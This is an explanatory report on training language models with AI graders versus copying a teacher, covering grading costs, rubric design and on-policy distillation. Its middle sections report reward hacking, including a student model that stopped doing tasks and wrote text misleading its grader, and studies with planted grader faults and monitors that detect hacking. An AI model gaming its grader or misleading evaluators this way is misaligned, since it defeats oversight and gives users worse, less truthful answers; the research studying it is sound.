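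Rezaei and colleagues write that grading calls dominate the cost of training. In the illustrative budget, whether they do depends on the grader. Grading with Fable costs $86,000, which is more than the student's computing costs even at R1-Zero's rate. Grading with V4.1 Flash costs $1,900, less than a third of even the lowest estimate for the student's computing.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that Chinese developers don't use the strongest models as graders during reinforcement learning, partly because they can't afford to. A company that can pay for a run like M1's can afford $86,000 for grading. It is harder to justify $856,000 for agent sessions, or about $445,000 for 5.3 million short attempts, which is more than DeepSeek's figure for the whole of R1. His point about cost is therefore too strong for a small run but reasonable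 for a large one. He also expects little benefit from such grading because graders are unreliable during training, but cost estimates can't test that.

Developers usually publish only the cost of the run that worked. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that most of the computing at AI companies goes into experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A developer that tries ten graders or rubrics at full length pays for ten runs. Staff are also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, so three months of that researcher's time costs about as much as a million grades from Fable. Tasks can also cost more than grading. One imitation shopping site, at the reported price of $20,000, costs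 more than ten times as much as V4.1 Flash's grades for the whole run.

### Cheaper ways to grade

One way to cut the cost is to have the large model write a rubric once per task, which a smaller model then applies to every attempt, as Gunjal and colleagues did. Suppose the 64,000 groups in the budget come from 12,800 tasks, each used five times. If Fable reads 1,500 tokens and writes 1,000 for each rubric, the rubrics cost less than $700 in total. This works best when the rubric contains the facts that the smaller model might not know.

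A developer can also train a small grader to imitate the large one. Fifty thousand grades from Fable would cost $4,200, and a grader with 8 billion parameters could learn from them and mark everything else. The preference model in Constitutional AI worked in much this way. The small grader may learn to judge only the kinds of attempts in its training data, while the student's attempts change as it trains. Shen and colleagues tested a related kind of grader, a classifier, that was less accurate on a similar set of problems than on the set it was trained for, even though a general model did better on the similar set. Fresh grades from the large model would help, at 8.4 cents each. Small graders can also be easier for the student to fool.

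Single-token verdicts save less money than their speed suggests. They remove nearly all the grader's writing, but with 500-token grades from Fable, writing makes up only 24% of the bill, and the grader still has to read every attempt. The saving would be much larger compared with using a grader that reasons for thousands of tokens, but the developer would also give up reasoning that might have helped the grader find a mistake.

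The choice of grader matters more for rubric scores than for single-token verdicts. When Shen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B as the grader with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 6 percentage points with single-token verdicts and by 17 with scores based on a general rubric. A developer with a weak grader may therefore get better results by asking it a simple question.

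The program could also grade only some of the attempts, such as four of the sixteen at a task, and drop the group if all four get the same result. On pass-or-fail tasks that the student solves 10% of the time, this avoids about half of the grading calls. But it also discards 58% of the groups that contain both successes and failures, after the student has used computing power to write them. Choosing tasks in advance, as Koyluoglu did, saves both grading calls and computing power.

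Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer, so if half of the tasks have such checks, the grading bill halves. But a program can reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format, and a program that checks only the answer gives full marks to a lucky guess. A developer can have a language model regrade only the rejected answers, which corrects the wrong rejections but doesn't catch the lucky guesses.

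Rezaei and colleagues went further and removed the grader. They gave a frozen copy of the original student the rubric along with the task. Given the rubric, Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78% without any training. The student then wrote one attempt without seeing the rubric and learned from the copy by on-policy distillation. Four students gained an average of 6.1 percentage points in medicine and 4.9 in science, slightly more than with GRPO and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Most of these results come from single runs, so the two methods are about equal.

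In the illustrative budget, this method would need one attempt per task instead of sixteen. It would use about a thirteenth of the computing, even with the copy's extra pass over each attempt, and would have no grading cost. But the copy can only teach what the student could already do if it were shown the criteria, so the student learns from the larger model's judgement only if that model wrote the rubric. Qwen3-4B, one of the four students, gained 3.4 points on HealthBench from GRPO and nothing from this method. In some settings, GRPO also did better than this method when it used a stronger grader than GPT-4o-mini.

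## When the student learns to please the grader

A grader's occasional mistakes matter mainly because the student's attempts change in response to the grades. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including any kind of bad answer that the grader reliably overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

A simplified calculation shows how it can happen even with a good grader. Suppose 50% of a student's attempts are right, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong in a way that the grader always accepts. The grader also accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the ordinary wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct 89% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the grader's acceptance rate for it, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

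| Rounds of training | Right answers | Wrong answers that always pass | Answers the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 51% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | 91% |
| 40 | 42% | 58% | 96% |
| 60 | 8% | 92% | 99% |

Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but several experiments have found the same pattern, in which the student improves at first and then gets worse while its grades keep rising. A developer who watched only the grades would miss the decline. Testing the grader beforehand would barely reveal the problem, because it affects only one answer in a hundred.

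With rubrics, the fault can lie in the grader, which may wrongly decide that a response meets a criterion, or in the rubric, which may leave out something important. A better grader misjudges less often, but it can't penalise a flaw that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Credit for criteria that the response didn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts and, in separate runs, on science prompts. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model from OpenAI, graded the other. Every 25 updates, a panel of three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the student's responses to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics as the training grader, so any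 disagreement came from the graders.

Their main measure covers only the criteria for which the student has started to earn credit since the last check:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
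| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the whole panel thought the student had failed to meet. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, this student peaked at 29.3% after 200 updates and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The student trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, when it reached 31.6%. For larger students, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

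Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. The panel can also make mistakes, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the estimates conservative.

Across the four runs, the graders wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something that the response had only implied or had left out. In the remaining 29%, the response was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, but the proportions were nearly the same for both. Splitting criteria with several parts might prevent many of the errors in the largest group.

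### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel of three models compare the trained student's responses with the original model's, with and without the rubric. For the medical student trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained student's response on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained student's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

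The likely cause is that it's easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but impossible to list every way an answer can be false, rambling or beside the point. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the student met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its responses became much longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a student on more balanced rubrics.

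A stronger grader reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best of the four runs, the panel preferred the trained student's responses on only 37.6% of prompts when it judged without a rubric. Language models can be biased judges, but they tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the student's shorter responses from before training is fairly convincing.

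This also weakens some of the results in earlier sections. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, for example, a stronger grader than the one used in training confirmed the students' gains, so errors by the training grader are unlikely to explain them. But the stronger grader also used rubrics, and the students may still have got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

### Graders that reason before they score

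A grader that reasons before giving a score should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference. They had it score a large set of responses from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, while others learned to write out reasoning like GPT-OSS-120B's first. The researchers then used the small graders to train students with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the students' responses to new prompts.

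Most students trained with graders that didn't reason eventually earned the top score of 9 from the training grader, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B collapsed. Larger graders, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the collapse and raised the peak before it. Neither a penalty for drifting from the original model nor rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B prevented it. Yet the 14-billion-parameter grader had agreed with GPT-OSS-120B very closely on ordinary responses, even more closely than a 4-billion-parameter grader that reasoned. Agreement on ordinary responses is therefore a weak predictor of how a grader will perform once a student is training against it.

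Students trained with the reasoning graders kept getting higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 updates. Liu and colleagues then read the responses of an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and instead wrote text that misled the grader about what the task allowed and how good the response was. It did this in all of the 100 or so examples they inspected. They rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to catch the trick, but the model still gave high scores.

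The trick also worked on a grader that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The student scored 89.6%, between DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, and nothing in the score showed that anything was wrong. The trick may work less well on newer graders, and students built on two other models scored lower on this benchmark.

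The reasoning graders had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues instead trained reasoning graders only to match its scores, the students got undeserved high scores from those graders but not from GPT-OSS-120B. A plausible explanation is that copying a grader's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a trick that works on the small grader works on the large one too. A developer who trains a small grader to imitate a large one therefore can't rely on the large one to check the results.

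### Planted faults and how to detect them

It's hard to study when hacking begins if nobody knows the grader's faults in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known faults in a system they call CHERRL. A 4-billion-parameter student received an ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its response had a certain feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific layout. The researchers recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the student started to exploit the bonus.

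Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The third column shows the odds that a good response had the feature early in training, divided by the odds that a bad one did. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a value below 1 means it was more common in bad responses.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Tasks | Odds ratio | Update at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
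| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of tasks, hacking began sooner when the feature was more common in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality then reinforces the feature too, so the student produces it and collects the bonus more often. Self-praise took much longer to emerge, so a trial run of 300 updates would have shown no sign of it.

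The hacking also made the students less capable. The student that learned to praise itself on health questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a student trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. This kind of damage does not always show up on a general benchmark with an AI judge. On Arena-Hard, the student that praised itself when following instructions scored 10.5, while the student trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

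Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the start of hacking from the training logs alone. Their best agent compared early and late responses, guessed what the shortcut was and counted how often it appeared. It found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 updates. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, and showing one of them the scores didn't help. A single response containing a blessing looks harmless, so the problem is visible only as a trend. Each run had one planted fault, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms or performance on a mixture of faults.

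### What the student takes from its grader

These results imply that a developer who wants to copy a stronger model through its grades can teach the student only what the grader recognises and rewards in the student's own attempts. That may be much less than the grader can do itself. The student also picks up the grader's preferences.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured both effects in 814 training runs. Students with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or wrote "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

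Some graders knew the answers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a smaller model that could see a reference answer. Training on their grades corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. The students also learned to decline questions when they were unsure, but a student without this training could do this about as well by answering each question 32 times and declining those on which its answers disagreed most.

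The graders' errors about whole categories of question spread much further. The training questions included twelve capitals of former states that the student, Llama-3.1-8B, answered correctly. The grader, Qwen3.5-9B with a strict threshold for acceptance, rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the student declined to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire, although none of these questions had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it named 94% of the capitals correctly, so it hadn't forgotten them.

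To confirm the cause, they used a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. The student declined 5% of questions about former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The problem was not visible in its overall accuracy or in how often it declined questions. The student also picked up preferences about style. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, it wrote long answers to new questions.

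These results may understate what grades can teach on other tasks. Factual questions are a hard case because a student can't work out a country's capital if it has never learned it.

### Can a student surpass its grader?

A student can in principle become better than its grader at a task, because it's often easier to recognise good work than to produce it. If the grader picks the best of sixteen attempts, the student can learn to write that well every time. The grader can then pick the best of sixteen better attempts. This can continue for as long as the grader can tell better work from worse, even after the student surpasses the grader's own skill at the task.

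There is some evidence for this. Motwani and colleagues' fiction-writing model improved when its only grader was a frozen copy of itself from before training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a student with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well on four benchmarks when it graded itself as when models with up to 30 billion parameters graded it. Yue and Vance rewarded students for matching the majority of their own earlier answers, and for declining to answer where there was no clear majority. On average, this worked as well as using an answer key to decide the rewards.

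Experiments in arithmetic are less encouraging. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using graders that couldn't see the right answers. Most of the graders were larger than the students. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the twelve pairings. In one pairing, the grader's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the student's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When the reward came from the right answers instead, the larger student gained 5.4 points, so it had room to improve, but the smaller student still showed no clear gain.

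Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model grade its own answers to the same kind of problem. During training, the share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. This was an extreme case, because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by not letting the student reason. When the student could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 9 points instead of 74.

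These results are compatible. A grader with no more skill than the student can still help if it usually rates better work higher, as it may with stories. It doesn't help when a wrong answer looks as good to it as a right one, as with a solution containing one arithmetic error. Many students will also find a flaw in the grader long before they reach its level. The Llama student that fooled GPT-OSS-120B earned excellent scores from that much more capable model without coming close to its ability.

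### Stronger graders and panels

Using a stronger grader is the best-supported remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it cut the final exploitation rate from 65% to about 20% and more than halved the loss of quality. In Wang's experiments with the smaller student, a grader with 1.5 billion parameters ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers. Within the same family, a grader with 3 billion parameters accepted 86%, and one with 7 billion accepted 47%, though that was still up from 16% at the start.

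Cost is a less convincing reason to choose a weak grader than it used to be. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini because Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger model they used for testing, cost about twenty times as much. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much newer model, now has the same off-peak prices as GPT-4o-mini.

Changing the grader's instructions can help as much as changing the grader. Zhou told a grader to recalculate the answer and reject it if unsure, but the grader still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. In a related version, the grader solved each problem without seeing the student's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. Using these grades as the training reward kept false acceptances at zero but didn't make the student more accurate.

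With this remedy, the grader can approve only answers it could find itself. That gives up the advantage that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and it limits the student to what the grader can solve rather than what it can judge. The remedy also needs a grader that can usually solve the task. On programming problems, a weak grader became slightly easier to fool when it wrote its own answer first.

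Adding graders helps much less than one might expect, because different models make similar mistakes. Zhou tried a panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three models did. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers a student had learned to write, barely fewer than the 57% its strictest member accepted alone. When Zhou trained a student against the panel, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Yue and Vance used a majority vote of five graders, and their two students still declined to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. Panels seem more useful for checking a student from outside, as Mahmoud and colleagues used theirs, than for producing the reward.

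### Changing the rubric during training

Developers can also update the rubric as the student finds gaps in it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare the student's current responses with those of an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares responses, this raised the student's win rate from 46.4% with fixed human rubrics to 55.0%. After a correction for response length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. On difficult science questions with fixed answers, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

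In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the rubric writer alongside the student, partly by rewarding the writer for criteria that separated good responses from bad ones. On the hard part of HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter student earned 36.6% of the available marks, compared with 27.8% with fixed rubrics, and an 8-billion-parameter student earned 42.3%, compared with 38.3%. They ran each experiment once, and the same model graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may itself be hacking. Updating rubrics can help, but it isn't yet reliable. When they tried the method from *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, their smaller student scored 8.0%, far below the untrained model's 22.5%.

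Another reason to update rubrics, from *DR Tulu* (2025), is that a student searching the web may find information that a rubric written from a model's memory doesn't cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training, and a developer could combine this with any of these methods.

A much simpler method is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each update, using the same selection for every attempt at a task. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then isn't rewarded every time. Yang and colleagues tested this on students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and had the stronger grader score the results late in training. The best gains were 3 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science. The method needs no extra calls to the grader, but it only slowed the decline.

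### Stopping early

Students often improve before they start hacking, so a developer can stop training early. In Yang and colleagues' medical run with the full rubric, the stronger grader's score for the 8-billion-parameter student peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and averaged 28.2% between updates 400 and 600. In science, the score peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by update 600. Stopping at the peak would have done better than dropping half the criteria and continuing to train, which gave late averages of 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science. It would also have saved more than half of the computing. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because it picks the peak in hindsight.

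To find that moment, the developer needs occasional checks by a grader that the student isn't training against. Yang and colleagues checked every 20 updates on 368 science prompts, which comes to about 11,000 grades over 600 updates. At the 8.4 cents per grade estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, these checks would cost about $930, compared with $86,000 for Fable to grade all 1,024,000 attempts in the same training budget.

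Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside grader. They had the student write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the student learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score, whereas GPT-4o-mini's own scores never gave a reason to stop training. But this signal can't detect what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the difference kept shrinking until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's responses when it judged without the rubric.

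## Grading compared with copying the teacher's words

Copying needs no grader and no continual new attempts, so it costs far less than grading. The example budget for a million grades used 12,800 tasks. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote one 6,000-token answer to each task, the answers would cost about $3,100, or half that at the batch price. Grading every attempt would cost $86,000.

Copying also works quickly at first. Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 60% on the 2024 AIME after Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts. But after the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose only with the logarithm of the number of prompts. On that trend, reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, five times as many.

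### What the teacher's text leaves out

The main weakness of copying is that it's off-policy, so the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Text with long reasoning helps somewhat because teachers often correct themselves in it, but a smaller student makes different kinds of mistakes from the ones its teacher corrects.

The problem can arise even when the teacher and student are the same model. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers. In theory this should have changed nothing, but the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. They suggest that any batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so the first updates change the model a little. After that, the model is training on text from an older version of itself, and the errors build up. They also cite earlier research in which students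 picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy.

### Why a stronger teacher can be a worse one

The most capable model isn't always the best one to copy. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers answer the same 5,000 maths problems with full reasoning, then trained five students separately on each teacher's answers. The table gives average scores on four maths tests for six of the teachers and two of the students.

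| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen2.5-7B after copying | Llama-3.1-8B after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 91.1% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 88.3% | 40.7% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4 billion | 87.3% | 51.8% | 28.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 85.2% | 52.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 82.5% | 52.0% | 26.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 72.7% | 35.2% | 14.5% |

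DeepSeek-R1 is about 170 times the size of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but none of the five students scored more than 0.3 points higher when trained on R1's answers than on the smaller model's. Four of the students were Qwen models, which may have favoured Qwen teachers, though the fifth, a Llama model, showed much the same pattern. The teacher's ability still matters to some extent, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, one of the weakest teachers on these problems, gave the worst results for every student.

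The researchers think that the best text is new to the student without being alien to it. To measure this, they take each token's rank in the student's list of likely next tokens and divide it by −log p, where p is the student's probability for the token. Lower ratios are better. Three invented tokens show how it works:

| Token | Student's probability | Rank | −log p | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
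| Obvious | 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Unexpected but plausible | 5% | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Alien | 0.5% | 40 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

For a whole answer, the ratio is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the −log p values. It predicted the order of the teachers with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). A developer can calculate it from a small sample before paying for a full dataset, although the evidence comes mainly from maths.

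*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a similar result in pretraining, where Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3.

Grading mostly avoids this problem, because the student never has to write like its grader. In the experiments on reward hacking, stronger graders were usually better. If a frontier model reasons in a style very unlike the student's, its grades may therefore be more useful than its text.

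### Copying and reinforcement learning on the same questions

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared copying with reinforcement learning on eight students from three model families. Each student trained both ways on the same questions. For copying, it made one pass through a teacher's answers, one per question. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, or a smaller one for the smallest student. For reinforcement learning, the students trained with GRPO and a program checked their answers, so this comparison did not test AI grades.

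The table gives average accuracy on three sets of maths problems:

| Student | Untrained | Copying | Reinforcement learning | Copying, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | Not tried |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | Not tried |
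| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | Not tried |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning beat copying for seven of the eight students. Copying followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone in all five cases that the researchers had the computing power to try. Some of the gaps are small, and another table in the paper lists 62.0% instead of 64.6% for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a difference of a point or two means little by itself, and the consistency across students is better evidence.

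The researchers tried to improve copying by keeping only correct answers, collecting several answers per question, making more passes through the data and changing the teacher, but copying never overtook reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B fell to 54.4%, well below its untrained score. The tests cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, which may have penalised a student for copying a teacher that reasons at length.

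The comparison also uses the same questions for both methods without matching their costs. Reinforcement learning cost more because it needed many attempts per question, and a developer could have spent the difference on having the teacher answer more questions.

The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, tended to answer questions by writing Python code and then making up the output. The made-up output was often right, so reinforcement learning rewarded this tendency. The teacher's text contained no such code, so copying it removed the tendency. Copying can therefore replace a bad method that a reward based only on the answer would reinforce whenever the answer was right.

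If an AI had given the grades, the students would also have learned from its mistakes, so the reinforcement learning results are probably close to the best that grading could achieve on such questions. There is still some evidence that grading can work better than copying. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with school maths, the smallest student did better when trained on Qwen3-8B's verdicts than on its answers.

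### Wider reach and greater reliability

Copying and reinforcement learning improve different things. Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to every question and calculated pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for k up to 128. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy more, while copying raised pass@k more when k was large. Copying let students occasionally solve problems they had almost never solved, and reinforcement learning made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The abstract of a related paper, *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, describes the same difference.

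GRPO gives the student no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Copying the teacher's words first makes such groups rarer, which would explain why combining the two methods works best.

The likely cause is a difference in what the two methods penalise. Let q(a) be the teacher's probability for an answer a, and p(a) the student's. Copying minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

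forward KL = Σ q(a) log(q(a) ÷ p(a))

Reinforcement learning behaves more like minimising the reverse KL, with q as an imaginary perfect teacher that spreads its probability over all the right answers:

reverse KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a) ÷ q(a))

Suppose a problem has two good methods, A and B, and a confused mixture of them that fails. Neither of these students has managed to match the teacher exactly:

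| Model | A | B | Confused mixture | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Narrow student | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL favours the broad student because it heavily penalises a student for almost never using a method that the teacher often uses. Reverse KL favours the narrow student because it heavily penalises writing what the teacher almost never writes. The narrow student succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 50% for the broad one. But if both students keep their habits on a new problem that only method B can solve, the broad student has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen attempts, and the narrow student has a 15% chance.

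Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of their pass@k results speculative, but *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) supports it with a more direct test. A student with 0.6 billion parameters learned to match the probabilities of a teacher with 4 billion. Switching from forward to reverse KL raised the student's average accuracy on 500 maths problems from 34.3% to 42.7%, but pass@k stayed the same or fell. The student trained with forward KL was also a more reliable starting point for later reinforcement learning.

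### A score for every token

On-policy distillation applies the reverse KL to the student's own attempts. At each position, p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The single-token score described earlier estimates the negative of this sum and takes less computation. Because the student chooses each token with probability p, the estimate is correct on average, but it is noisier than the full sum.

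The developers of Qwen3 compared this with reinforcement learning, starting from a student that had already copied a teacher's text. Thinking Machines reproduces their figures:

| Training | 2024 AIME | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

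On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU time. Thinking Machines then tried it on their own student, which had reached 60% on the AIME by copying, and the score rose to 70% after about 150 updates. They calculate that reaching 70% by further copying would take nine times as much computing if the teacher's answers already existed, and about thirty times as much if the teacher had to write them. Both figures depend on their estimate that copying would need 2 million prompts. They based the calculation on a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used Qwen3-8B in the experiment because it worked slightly better.

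In a more controlled experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on maths with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Its attempts were also shorter and its batches smaller, so overall it needed 50 to 100 times less computing. Much of the advantage comes from scoring every token instead of giving one score per attempt. But the teacher existed only because reinforcement learning had already found a good strategy by trial and error. On-policy distillation can copy such a strategy with little computing, but it doesn't replace the search for one.

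These comparisons are all with reinforcement learning on subjects such as maths, so they don't show how on-policy distillation compares with AI grading on essays or medical advice.

A student that matches its teacher perfectly can't surpass it, but a small change to the method can get round this. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite the score for a token using a reference model's probability r:

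log q − log p = (log q − log r) − (log p − log r)

The first bracket is a reward for choosing tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the reference model does, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Multiplying the reward by a number λ greater than one pushes the student past the teacher, in the direction that training moved the teacher. If the reference model gives a token 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, then λ = 1.5 makes the student's target about 57%, before rescaling. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter student surpassed the specialist models that taught it maths and programming.

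All of this requires the teacher's probabilities, so in practice the teacher has to be an open-weight model or the developer's own.

### When the teacher's probabilities mislead

Choosing a teacher is at least as hard for on-policy distillation as for copying. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it to match a 7-billion-parameter model with slightly higher scores. The student lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. The same happened when the teacher was an earlier version of the student. The two teachers came from the same model family and training process, and in practice they pushed the student towards the same behaviour.

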